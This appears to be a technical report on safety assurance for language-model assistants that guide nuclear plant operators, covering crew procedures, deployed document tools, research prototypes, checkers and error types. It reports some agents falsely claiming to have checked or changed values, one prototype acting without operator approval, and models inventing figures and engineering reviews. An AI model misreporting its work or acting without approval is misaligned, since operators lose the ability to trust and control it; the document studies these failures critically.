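# Safety assurance for conversational assistants that guide nuclear plant operators

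## Control-room crews, their procedures and the assistants now in use

A conversational assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language, using a language model trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Nuclear power companies in the United States began installing these assistants in 2024, mostly to search documents. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For these assistants, the hardest case would be the control room, where licensed operators run the reactor from approved written instructions. Guidance from an assistant would add a step between those instructions and the operators' actions. As of late 2026, the assistants on sale to US plants do not guide operators in this way, though at least one vendor has announced plans to move towards it.

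### The crew

The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text for inspectors, describes how a typical crew works. Its chapter on operations dates from 2013, and each plant has its own version of the rules, but the roles are much the same across the country.

The shift manager holds a senior reactor operator's licence and is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant. The shift manager also declares emergencies and directs the response until a designated manager takes over. The unit supervisor, also a senior operator, commands one reactor and directs its unit operators, usually two, who hold reactor operator licences and work the controls. One stays at the controls, watches the panels and may not leave until relieved. The other runs tests and handles anything that would distract the first. Non-licensed operators work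 outside the control room, opening valves, taking readings and reporting what they find.

The manual lists a legal minimum of two senior operators and two reactor operators per shift for a site with one running reactor. Its example of a full shift has twelve people, including six non-licensed operators.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted, the NRC introduced the shift technical advisor, a person trained in reactor physics and thermodynamics who gives the crew an independent assessment when something goes wrong. This role is probably the closest human precedent for an assistant that advises operators, although no assistant now on sale to US plants can see the control-room instruments as the advisor can.

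### The layers of instruction

Normal operating procedures cover planned work, such as starting a pump or raising power. Alarm procedures cover the hundreds of alarm tiles on the panels, giving the setpoint, likely causes and actions to take for each. Abnormal procedures cover faults, such as the loss of a cooling pump, that need a prompt response but may not require a shutdown.

Procedures differ in how closely workers must consult them during a task. The NRC manual describes "continuous use" procedures, which the worker holds and reads at every step, for tasks that are complex or rare, or where a mistake could directly affect nuclear safety. A "reference use" procedure need only be at the job site. "Information use" procedures are mostly administrative, and workers follow them from memory.

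After a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) or an accident, the crew turns to the emergency operating procedures. Older versions were largely organised by event, so the crew had to work out what had broken before choosing instructions. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had plants adopt procedures based on symptoms, such as pressure, temperature and water level, that a crew can act on without knowing the cause. These procedures also cover a much wider range of accidents, including some worse than those the plant's designers had to allow for. Many plants still use event-specific instructions once the diagnosis is clear. Dozens of alarms can sound at once after a trip, and under the manual, crews suspend the formal one-by-one response until the rate becomes manageable.

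If fuel damage has begun or is near, the crew moves to severe accident guidelines. These are looser and list possible actions, such as injecting water from an unusual source or venting the containment building, along with the harm each might do. Specialists in a technical support centre usually weigh the options, and the control-room crew carries out the decision.

Technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence, apply throughout. They set which equipment must be working in each operating state and how long the plant may run without it before it must shut down or take another specified action. A senior operator may depart from them in an emergency when protecting the public requires it.

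### How a crew works through a step

Many pressurised-water reactors have emergency procedures in two columns. The left column gives an action and the result the crew should see. The right column, headed "response not obtained", gives what to do if that result does not appear. The step below and its numbers are invented. A steam generator is the heat exchanger in which heat from the reactor boils water into steam that drives the turbine.

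| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| 7. Check water level in steam generator A: above 30% and not falling. | Start the standby feedwater pump. IF level is still falling after 2 minutes, THEN go to procedure LF-1, step 1. |

The supervisor circles step number 7 and reads the step aloud. The operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator heard it correctly. The operator then reads the instrument and reports the parameter, value, units and trend in that order, for example "level 24 per cent and falling". The supervisor repeats the report back.

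Since 24 per cent is too low, the supervisor reads the right-hand column. The operator finds the switch for the standby pump and pauses to check it. A second operator then does a peer check. According to the NRC manual, this means confirming that the first operator is on the correct step, expects the right result and knows what to do if the pump fails to start, rather than just agreeing. The operator turns the switch, and when the step is complete the supervisor draws a slash through the circle. For irreversible actions, such as one that might trip the plant, the procedure can call for two people to verify the action together and sign for it.

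These habits catch some errors but miss others. Suppose the supervisor had taken the step from an assistant's answer, which wrongly gave the limit as 20 per cent. Everyone would repeat "20 per cent" back accurately. The true reading of 24 per cent would satisfy the check, and if the level were steady at the time, the pump would stay off. Repeating back confirms that the listener heard the speaker correctly, but it doesn't catch a wrong number that the speaker started with. The peer check might catch the error, but only if the second operator compares the step with the approved document.

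### Procedures on a screen

Some plants have replaced paper with computerised procedures, which run on conventional software. Engineers usually sort them into three types:

- Type 1 shows the text on a screen, sometimes with links between procedures and a way to mark the place.
- Type 2 adds live plant data. For the step above, it would display the actual level beside the limit and indicate whether the condition holds.
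- Type 3 adds controls, so that the operator can start the pump from the procedure screen. Some versions can also run a series of steps automatically once the operator authorises it.

In all three, the software displays instructions that reviewers approved in advance. It may have faults, such as a wrong sensor link or a badly coded condition, but it does not compose the instructions itself, whereas a language model does unless its designers prevent it.

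### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text, roughly a word or part of a word. A computer adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further so that its continuations take the form of useful replies. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The program does not always pick the most probable fragment, so the same question can produce different wording on different days. Training does not give the model a dependable copy of a particular plant's current procedures.

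Retrieval is the usual remedy. A program divides the approved documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, and the program can show where they came from. *Natural Language Processing in the Nuclear Industry*, a review by Fayyaz, Elouataoui and colleagues (2026), lists retrieval among the techniques that researchers have proposed for handling nuclear terminology and for making answers more accurate and easier to interpret. It also calls for more testing in real plants.

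A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) reports that general-purpose models "tend to hallucinate" when users press them for details such as thermal-hydraulic safety margins, which measure how far coolant conditions are from the point where fuel would overheat. The university's own tool, RADIANT-LLM, gives the source and page number with each answer so that an engineer can check it. Other designs use a second pass by a language model to look for unsupported statements. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) describes one at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research body. It searches reports on decommissioning old plants, drafts an answer, checks the draft for hallucination and adds citations. In an early test on questions chosen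 by experts, it answered 80% correctly or partly correctly. This was a prototype for decommissioning reports, so the figure does not carry over to operating procedures. The test does show that a system with retrieval, citations and a hallucination check can still fail on a fifth of questions, and for a procedure step, a partly correct answer might well count as a failure too.

### What plants use in 2026

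Almost all public information about the products now in plants comes from the companies that sell them and the industry groups that commissioned them. It covers the products' functions much better than their performance.

The first installation was at Diablo Canyon in California. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the start-up Atomic Canyon announced in November 2024 that its Neutron Enterprise software had gone into commercial use there. The plant's owner, PG&E, wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. The software uses retrieval to do this.

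On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole North American fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organisations had chosen the company through a competition. They were EPRI; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners set standards and share lessons from incidents; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Constellation Energy, which owns the largest US nuclear fleet, was among the early users in a six-month pilot.

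NIVA launched with two working functions. The Knowledge Assistant uses NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports to answer questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and users can ask follow-up questions about the results. Both cite their source records. NIVA retrieves passages with FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of NRC material. A language model that the launch announcement does not name then writes the answers, so the size of FERMI's training set is little evidence of how faithfully NIVA restates what it finds.

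A third function, troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for an NRC symposium in March, described it as producing plans for "degraded components or system conditions" and scheduled it for the second quarter. By August the company was aiming to start a pilot later in 2026. EPRI, which leads the troubleshooting work, already offers its members a trial version of a separate troubleshooting program called TroubleBot. According to Czeszumska, an engineer enters a problem and can upload drawings and manuals, and TroubleBot returns a table of evidence for and against possible explanations, with page references.

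NIVA's main competitor is Nuclearn, an Arizona company founded in 2021. Its products include AtomAssist, a document assistant, and tools for engineering work and for corrective action programmes, through which plants record problems and track repairs. The reactor developer NuScale (2026) is deploying AtomAssist for its engineers after a trial that cut the time to find information by as much as 80%. This figure does not measure how often the engineers found the right information.

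Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes at length from an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) during the year, and most did. Nuclearn counted more than 65 US partners. The magazine also found that assistants from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon are not involved in plant operations and give their output to people. According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the same article, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects that AI will not make decisions about running plants in the short or long term because of the regulation and risk involved.

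His forecast concerns decisions, so it does not rule out advice. Two days after NIVA's launch, Nuclearn (2026) announced a partnership with GSE Solutions, which builds the simulators on which operators train. GSE will add AI to its simulators so that instructors can write scenarios in ordinary language and get automatic summaries of a crew's performance. Nuclearn will use simulator data to build new functions into its own platform, including "AI-assisted operator decision support". The announcement gives no date for that function and leaves open whether operators would use it during a shift or only in training and planning, which would be very different products. GSE's chief executive promised that training would stay aligned with approved plant procedures.

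### Four uses

"An assistant for operators" can refer to several kinds of tool, and the evidence needed to trust one depends heavily on which kind it is. They differ mainly in how much time passes and how many people are involved before an answer can affect the plant.

| Use | A typical request | What comes between answer and action | Position in US plants, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Has this type of valve failed elsewhere? | Staff read the sources, often over hours or days | Widespread |
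| Finding the right procedure | Which procedure covers this alarm? | The crew opens the approved document and can see whether it fits | Possible where an assistant can search the station's own procedures |
| Guiding routine steps | What is the next step, and what should the level be? | Repeating back, peer checks, and the approved text if someone has it open | No announced deployment; experimental systems only |
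| Advising in an emergency | Level is falling and the pump will not start. What now? | The same checks, with minutes or less to make them | No announced deployment |

The second use is already found in plants. World Nuclear News reports that Neutron, unlike NIVA, connects to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. This connects it to documents, not to instruments or controls. A procedure for the wrong pump may be easy to spot, because the pump's name is at the top, but one for the right pump in the wrong operating state would be harder to notice.

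NIVA's troubleshooting function does not fit neatly into any row. The NRC manual describes problems in which equipment has degraded but has not yet reached the point where a procedure requires action. Operators and engineers then form a team, weigh the risks and write a plan with interim limits and actions, which managers approve before the crew carries it out. EPRI has said the new function will help write plans for degraded components. A draft from NIVA would presumably go through the same team and the same approval, so it would get more scrutiny than an answer given to an operator at the panel. But any mistake the review missed would reach the crew as part of an instruction that managers had approved.

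## How an assistant produces an instruction, and how its design can limit it

The evidence on how an assistant would guide a crew through procedures comes from research prototypes. Most run on reactor simulators, and two were tried on laboratory rigs, one with electric heaters and one with liquid sodium. The developers tested their own prototypes, usually on a handful of scenarios, and no experiment had a licensed crew follow the assistant's instructions.

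### Following one request

In the invented step from the previous section, the crew checks that the water level in steam generator A is above 30% and not falling. In this example, the level is 24% and falling, and the operator asks the assistant what to do. The system must complete six tasks to answer.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the plant state | Sensor values with their times and units | "Level A: 24%, falling" | The value belongs to generator B, or stopped updating a minute ago |
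| Choose the procedure | The plant state, the question, the procedure already open | A procedure and step number | The procedure covers the right pump in the wrong operating state |
| Fetch the current revision | The procedure and step number | The approved text of step 7 | The text comes from an old revision with a different limit |
| Evaluate the condition | The limit and the reading | "Not met: use the right-hand column" | The check covers "above 30%" and omits "not falling" |
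| Word the instruction | The text of the right-hand column | "Start the standby feedwater pump" | The two-minute condition that follows is missing |
| Record the place | The step, the time, the operator's report | "Step 7 open, timer running" | The record shows step 7 complete before the pump has started |

An error in an early step carries through to later ones. If the system misreads the level as 34% and steady, the pump will stay off even if every later step works correctly.

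Computerised procedures can already do most of these jobs without a language model. Ulrich, Folk and colleagues point out in *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* that replacing paper procedures with digital ones also changes how a plant writes, approves, issues and preserves them as controlled records. An assistant relies on this document control to get the correct revision. A language model can't tell from the wording of a step whether a newer version exists, so the document system has to give it only the issued one.

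Retrieval can also return too little of the right document. An Idaho National Laboratory study, *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, used a method that fetches pages of a plant's technical specifications. If an assistant fetched pages of a procedure this way, it could retrieve a step without the caution printed just before it on the previous page.

A language model adds something new when it interprets a loosely worded question and when it words the answer, but several of the prototypes let it do much more.

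### Live readings in a prompt

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas A&M system in which the model handles almost every step after the sensor readings. The rig has three connected fluid loops, four electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, and a motorised rod that imitates a control rod. A digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment, forecasts how the rig will respond to a change.

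The assistant works in seven steps. It takes the operator's question, collects the readings, calculates the power, arranges the results as labelled text, joins that text to the question, sends it all to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and displays the reply. The model's standing instructions include the operating limits of 80°C for the coolant loops and 200°C for the heaters. The model has no tools, so it can't run a calculation or look anything up while it writes.

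The paper prints one exchange in full. The rig was idle at about 26°C, and the user wanted 1.89 kW of electrical output. The prompt contained the current readings and the twin's forecast for the higher power, and the user asked for an analysis of both, including any safety concerns. GPT-4o copied the numbers accurately and gave the right temperature limits, but it treated the idle rig as underperforming. It described the loop temperatures as "significantly lower than expected" and inferred insufficient heat generation. The "expected" values were actually a forecast for a power level that nobody had selected yet. An operator who took this literally might look for a heater fault that didn't exist.

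It then advised moving the rod to about 65.91% to raise the power to about 5.33 kW. The true heating power for that demand was 5.00 kW, so the answer repeated a 6.6% error by the twin. Moving the rod alone also might not have raised the power at all. It would in many reactors, but this rig gets its heat from electric heaters, and Lim and colleagues list the heater and the rod as separate control signals.

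The paper's account of the test is more favourable than the exchange it prints. It credits the model with recommending 5% rod movements, 30-second holds and a pause at 80%, but the printed answer only recommends gradual adjustment. The details may come from another run, but such variation would itself be a problem if operators needed the same advice each time. The twin forecast temperatures 2 to 4 degrees too low, which the paper calls conservative. For a maximum temperature limit, a low forecast errs in the unsafe direction, although the heaters in this test were more than 100 degrees below their limit. In a separate check, the researchers entered impossible data, such as negative flow rates, and reported that the model flagged it.

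The university is going further with AROMA-GPT, an assistant that Texas A&M Engineering describes as intended for safely supervising and controlling advanced reactors. Liu told the university that the group's document tool does the reading and "you just need to verify". That is reasonable for an engineer who has an afternoon to check a report. In the rig's example, verifying the answer would have meant checking 31 measurements and a forecast, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

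### Turning procedures into data

A program can choose branches and evaluate conditions much more reliably if the procedure exists as data and not just as text. Idaho National Laboratory is using language models to convert procedures into this form. In *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, Kim, Ulrich and colleagues give the model a fixed output format and rules for how steps and substeps nest. They compare its output with versions that people prepared, and reviewers refine the rules and correct the results.

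The layout of these documents affects what they mean. In the invented step 7, "go to procedure LF-1" applies only if the level is still falling two minutes after the pump starts. A conversion that attached those words to the left-hand column would send the crew to LF-1 when nothing was wrong. In *Beyond Digitization*, Ulrich, Kim and colleagues tried several conversion methods and found that the output was closest to the source documents when people refined the prompts. They also concluded that no single data structure suits both efficient conversion and use in operation.

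I would expect the main safety benefit to come from timing.

The conversion happens once, away from the control room, and reviewers can spend weeks on it, whereas an operator has seconds to judge a freshly written answer. But any error the reviewers miss will reappear every time a crew uses the procedure.

Once a procedure has been converted correctly, following it doesn't require a language model. In *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues used an emergency procedure for losing all alternating-current power. The procedure had 36 main steps and was stored as a graph, a network of steps and the links between them. Experts picked seven yes-or-no plant conditions, such as whether the emergency diesel generators were available. Of the 128 combinations of these conditions, 96 were physically possible. An ordinary program followed the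 procedure for each one, taking the "response not obtained" branch wherever a check failed. The same conditions always produce the same path, whereas a language model's answers can vary.

The study assumed the plant conditions, so it didn't test sensor readings. The program also stopped wherever the text sent the operator to a different procedure. An assistant could end up in the wrong document at these transfers, which have yet to be tested.

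### Agents that act on a simulator

In *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, Lee, Kim and Yu (2025) of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute let language models operate a simulated reactor rather than only give advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency distributes the simulator they used, which models a small pressurised-water reactor. Their agent uses function calling, in which the model writes the name of a prepared function and the values to use, and ordinary code runs the function. Separate neural networks diagnose faults and predict the coolant temperature.

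The agent and a human each heated up the simulated reactor ten times. The agent was about 7% faster, taking around 1,500 seconds every time, while the human's times ranged from about 1,500 to 1,700. In another test, the researchers simulated a steam-line break and told the agent to start cooling the reactor if it expected a shutdown. The agent diagnosed the fault and tried to cool the reactor, but the cooldown failed because of limitations in the simulator.

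The procedure test is more relevant to guiding a crew. The agent asked for confirmation before carrying out each step, but it occasionally reported checking a variable or changing a value when it had not. It did the work when the user explicitly told it to try again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't built all the functions the procedure needed, which made it hard to tell whether the agent had done every step correctly.

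This is a failure in recording the place in the procedure, and repeating the report back would not catch it. A record of the function calls would show that no check took place, so the software should build its progress display from that record and never from the model's account of its own work. Even then, a single written instruction can involve several unstated operations on different screens, as noted by Liang (2025), whose AutoGraph framework links procedure steps to on-screen controls.

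*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, a later journal article (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that combines documents, functions and a prediction module. In one experiment, the agent had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons in the coolant and so affects reactor power. Another experiment tested whether the agent could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual, and the article presents this adaptability as a strength. In a control room, using such a procedure would mean giving the crew instructions that nobody had approved.

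The group's later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of organising such an agent. Each design made 100 attempts at a reactor trip and restart, a task with 26 steps and 66 actions. One design gave all the work to a single GPT-4o agent, and the other split it among a planner, a leader that approved or rejected plans, and an executor. The completion rate was 66.12% for the single agent and 78.46% for the team. The paper defines this rate as the percentage of successful completions, but 100 pass-or-fail runs can't produce a fraction of a percent, so the figures may be averages of how much of the task each run completed.

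The two designs failed for different reasons. The single agent effectively lost procedure constraints it had retrieved earlier as its conversation grew. In the team, the leader blocked faulty plans before they reached the simulator, but runs sometimes stalled because the planner couldn't produce a plan the leader would accept.

### How much the model is free to write

For safety, the most useful way to compare these systems is by how much of the final instruction comes from the language model.

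| Design | What the model writes | What the operator would see for step 7 | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Everything | A sentence based on the prompt and the model's training | Any word or number |
| Answer with citations | Everything, with references | A similar sentence with a link to the procedure | The sentence may not match the passage it cites |
| Exact display | Only the identifier of a passage | Step 7, copied by software from the approved file | The choice of procedure, revision or step |
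| Explanation of a computed result | An account of what other software found | "24% is below 30%, so the check fails", with an explanation | The computation, or anything the explanation adds or omits |

The Texas A&M testbed gives free-form answers. The document assistants now in plants mostly give answers with citations, which suit staff who have time to open the source. If an operator has to open the source to check every answer, the assistant offers little advantage over going straight to the source.

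For procedure steps, exact display looks like the strongest of the four. It rules out a changed limit or a missing "not", as long as the designers don't let the model add a summary above the approved text, since operators may read only the summary. The remaining error is choosing the wrong passage, which is serious but easier to test for than wording errors, because a plant has a finite list of procedures and steps, while the number of sentences a model could write is unlimited.

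An assistant that only displays approved text word for word can't answer "why is this alarm sounding?" if no approved document contains the answer. An explanation of a computed result could help in that case.

### PRO-AID and the claim about hallucination

The clearest example is Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis). *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes connecting PRO-AID to GPT-4 and testing the combination on a liquid sodium loop.

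PRO-AID finds faults by checking whether sensor readings agree with physics. The sodium loop includes an economiser, a heat exchanger in which hot sodium on its way to be purified warms the cooler sodium coming back. If the flow is the same on both sides and little heat escapes, the hot side should cool by as many degrees as the cold side warms. The difference between the two is called a residual:

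r = (T_hot,in − T_hot,out) − (T_cold,out − T_cold,in)

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the hot side cools from 300°C to 200°C and the cold side warms from 150°C to 250°C. Both changes are 100 degrees, so the residual is zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot side appears to cool by only 90 degrees and the residual becomes −10. The nonzero residual shows that something is wrong, but this equation alone can't show which sensor is faulty.

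To find out, PRO-AID uses many such equations, each involving a different set of sensors and components. Every fault disturbs some residuals and leaves others at zero, and this pattern is the fault's signature. In the experiment, the facility's operators added a 10-degree error to TC 117, the thermometer at the economiser's hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. The delay was deliberate, because the software waits until a change is too large to be measurement noise. The pattern matched the signature of a fault in TC 117.

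A Python program called the "symbolic engine" sits between PRO-AID and GPT-4. It stores the links between faults, residuals and sensors, and selects the information that goes into the model's prompt. The operator can ask for the diagnosis, request an analysis of one sensor's data, or type any other question.

Argonne claims in a press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, that the engine constrains what the model can output, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". The paper doesn't support this. It describes how the engine controls what goes into the prompt, but no step that checks the finished answer against the data. Good input makes false statements less likely, but GPT-4 can still produce them.

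The printed answers are mostly correct, and the main diagnosis is right. They also have gaps:

- Asked for the diagnosis, the agent lists the sensors behind each residual and then gives "the unique set of sensors involved". This set leaves out four that appear in its own list. They seem to be virtual sensors, meaning values calculated from other readings, so the omission may be deliberate, but the answer doesn't mention it.
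- Asked why it had ruled out the other faults, the agent names F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. The diagnosed fault is F6. F5 is missing, and a reader can't tell whether the agent forgot it or the system has no such fault.
- The agent correctly judges another thermometer, TC 119, to be working normally. Yet it bases this on a rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings, which resemble the signs it had given for the fault in TC 117. The engine computed the statistics, but the verdict was the model's interpretation.

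None of these would have misled anyone about TC 117, but they show that the engine can fail to catch omissions and loosely supported conclusions. The system can also optionally keep the agent's answers in the prompt for later questions, so a mistake in one answer could become a premise of the next. One injected fault in one sensor is far too little evidence for a claim of elimination. Dave and colleagues' account is more careful than the press release, and they warn that designers must constrain the model to keep it from spreading inaccurate information.

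A stricter version would have conventional software print the fault, the residuals and the full sensor list, and leave only a clearly marked explanation to the model. Designers would also need to show operators whether an answer comes from a diagnostic tool or from the model's own reasoning. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a related system that sends some questions to diagnostic tools and, for others, puts background knowledge into the prompt and has the model work out the answer. Both kinds of answer are written in the same fluent prose, although only those from the tools contain a computed result.

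### Barriers around the model

Designers can also put limits around the model, whichever of the four designs they choose. The simplest is a read-only data link, which lets the assistant receive plant data but not send commands. In the strictest form, the hardware can carry signals in only one direction. The Korean agent could not have moved a control rod through a read-only link. But the operator can still carry out a wrong recommendation by hand, and a faulty sensor or network attack can still give the assistant false data.

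If the assistant can send commands, human approval has to replace the missing barrier. *NuHF Claw* (Xiao, 2026) proposes requiring approval when the estimated risk passes a threshold. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) reports tests of another Korean prototype in two scenarios. The prototype never acted before approval in 20 runs, but those runs all began with an automatic alarm. When an operator makes a request and no incident is active, it executes the plan without waiting for approval. A language model also interprets the operator's reply as approval, refusal or a question, so it could in principle mistake "go on" for permission. A physical button for approval would avoid that mistake.

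The planner in the same prototype has a fixed output format, with fields for a summary, the actions with their values, a verification method, the risks, and a way to undo the change. Software can reject a plan with a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it can't tell from the format whether 90% was the right power to ask for. Requiring a verification method also doesn't ensure that verification happens, and the prototype had no dedicated stage that re-read the instruments afterwards to decide whether the action had worked. Han and colleagues counted a run as successful if the alarm, report, approval, action and closure all took place, so their perfect score measures completion of the sequence, not the final state of the reactor.

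A separate rule-based checker can also examine the content. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a list of 25 permitted actions and a procedure stored as a graph. Conventional rules tested each proposed action before it reached the simulator. In a small demonstration, the rules accepted two actions and rejected four. One rejected action would have set a feedwater valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A setting of 1 passed because the range rule doesn't account for how much water the plant needs.

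The checker also rejected the agent's proposal to trip the reactor, because the current step had no link to that action. The proposal may well have been wrong, but a rule that keeps an assistant within the procedure could also suppress a justified warning to shut down. Designers would therefore have to decide which recommendations should always reach the crew.

A checker offers less protection if it shares the weaknesses of the system it checks. In the experiment by Cha and colleagues, the leader and the planner both ran on GPT-4o, so one misunderstanding could affect both. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two gates. The first tests whether the equipment is available, and the second applies fixed safety rules and then asks a language model to judge the overall risk. The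 rules always give the same verdict for the same input, but the model's judgement needs separate testing.

Physics simulation is another possible check. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to write control-rod commands and judged each one by simulating its effect on power. They present the model as one part of a larger safety system, and their results don't cover faulty sensors. If the simulation starts from a wrong reading, an action can pass the check even though it is wrong for the plant's actual state.

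When sources are missing or contradict each other, it is often safest for the assistant to give no instruction. An assistant that finds two revisions of step 7, with limits of 30% and 20%, should show the conflict and leave the crew to consult the controlled copy. The system by Kim and colleagues instead uses a language model to generate an alternative when it needs to replace a failed step and finds no relevant passage in the manual. The new step has to pass both gates, but no approved text supports it.

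Refusal works only if the software can detect that something is missing. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prepares input files for reactor simulations and flags gaps in the design data. The tool used all of the structured data it received but only about 88% of the text in PDF files. If a system like this failed to extract a caution from a procedure, it might not detect the gap.

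The last barrier is a display that shows when the assistant has failed. If the assistant loses its data link, it should mark its last answer as out of date, show when the readings stopped, and display the last step the crew confirmed so that they can continue on paper. The same applies to an agent that stalls, as the Korean team did when its leader kept rejecting plans. This barrier covers only faults that the software can detect, so it will not reveal an agent that wrongly reports a check as complete.

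Correct text from the wrong procedure could pass all these barriers. Suppose the plant is at full power, and the assistant selects a procedure that is for the right pump but applies only when the plant is shut down. The text is approved and current, and its format is valid. A checker that compares the action with the selected procedure will find that they agree. No source is missing, so the assistant does not refuse, and the status display shows no fault. To catch the error, conventional software would have to compare the procedure's entry conditions with the plant's operating state before displaying any step. The screen would also have to keep the procedure's title and entry conditions in view so that the crew could make the same comparison.

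## What kinds of wrong answer it gives, and how often

An assistant can make at least seven kinds of error that could mislead a crew, such as quoting accurately from the wrong procedure. There appear to be no published error rates for an assistant guiding licensed operators through a plant's procedures. The closest evidence comes from a written exam, document tests at US national laboratories, and benchmarks from other fields, including business paperwork and a computer game.

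### Seven errors and their causes

These examples use the invented step 7, with its 30% limit on steam generator level.

| Error | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong procedure | The plant is at full power, and the assistant opens the procedure for a shut-down plant | Retrieval, or a misread plant state |
| Skipped or reordered step | The assistant goes from step 6 to step 8 | Reasoning, or a lost place in the procedure |
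| Wrong value or unit | The assistant gives the limit as 20% | Hallucination, if the fetched text gives 30% |
| Lost caution | The answer omits a printed warning to limit the flow into a hot, dry steam generator | Retrieval, if the warning was on a page the system did not fetch; otherwise an omission in the wording |
| Outdated revision | The assistant quotes last year's limit word for word | Retrieval |
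| Condition judged met when it is not | The assistant reports that a level of 24% and falling passes the check | Reasoning |
| Invented instruction | "Open the bypass valve two turns", which is in no procedure | Hallucination |

The cause of a wrong answer determines which safeguard could work. A hallucination check could catch an invented valve instruction, but it would pass an answer based on an outdated revision, because the fetched passage supports the answer. Checking an answer sentence by sentence would also miss an omitted caution, because nothing in the remaining sentences is wrong. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has a category for answers like this, which are correct and come from the right documents but miss critical details.

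Several of these causes turned up when Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, tried retrieval on about 7,000 pages of documents for the Farley plant in Alabama. They asked a small language model about the containment building and the system that sprays water into it after an accident to hold down the pressure. Four of the tests went wrong in different ways:

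- The search fetched the wrong document, and the model replied that it didn't know the building's design pressure.
- The model gave the right pressure, 54 pounds per square inch, but cited a table that doesn't contain it. The plant's own document has the same wrong reference.
- The search found nothing relevant, and the model answered from its training. The answer happened to be right.
- The model expanded MSLB, which stands for main steam-line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak".

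The prompt told the model not to invent information and to admit when it was unsure. An operator who believed the last answer would picture a very different accident. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* adds a fifth failure, refusing to answer, which is usually safer than a wrong answer but takes up the crew's time.

A larger model made a subtler mistake. Mapes and colleagues asked AiVA, their laboratory's assistant based on GPT-4o, to draft part of an application to raise Farley's power. The temperature of the coolant returning to the reactor should have been 541.1°F, but AiVA gave 554.2°F without retrieval and 553.8°F with ten pages of Farley documents in the prompt. The second figure and the 557.4°F limit beside it appear in an application from another plant, Shearon Harris. The prompt had included other plants' applications as examples, so the model probably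 copied both numbers. A reviewer who checked only whether the temperature looked reasonable might have missed the error, because the figure was correct for another reactor. Both drafts also described engineering reviews that nobody had carried out.

### The operator licensing exam

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (July 2026), Hwang, Lee and Alam tested a language model on past papers from the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC set for human candidates until it discontinued the exam in 2022. The exam covered plant components, reactor physics and thermodynamics.

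The questions came from all 14 exam papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, half for pressurised-water reactors and half for boiling-water reactors. Each paper had 50 questions with four possible answers. The public copies mark three questions as deleted, which left 697. To pass, a candidate had to score at least 80% on a single paper, with no rounding up.

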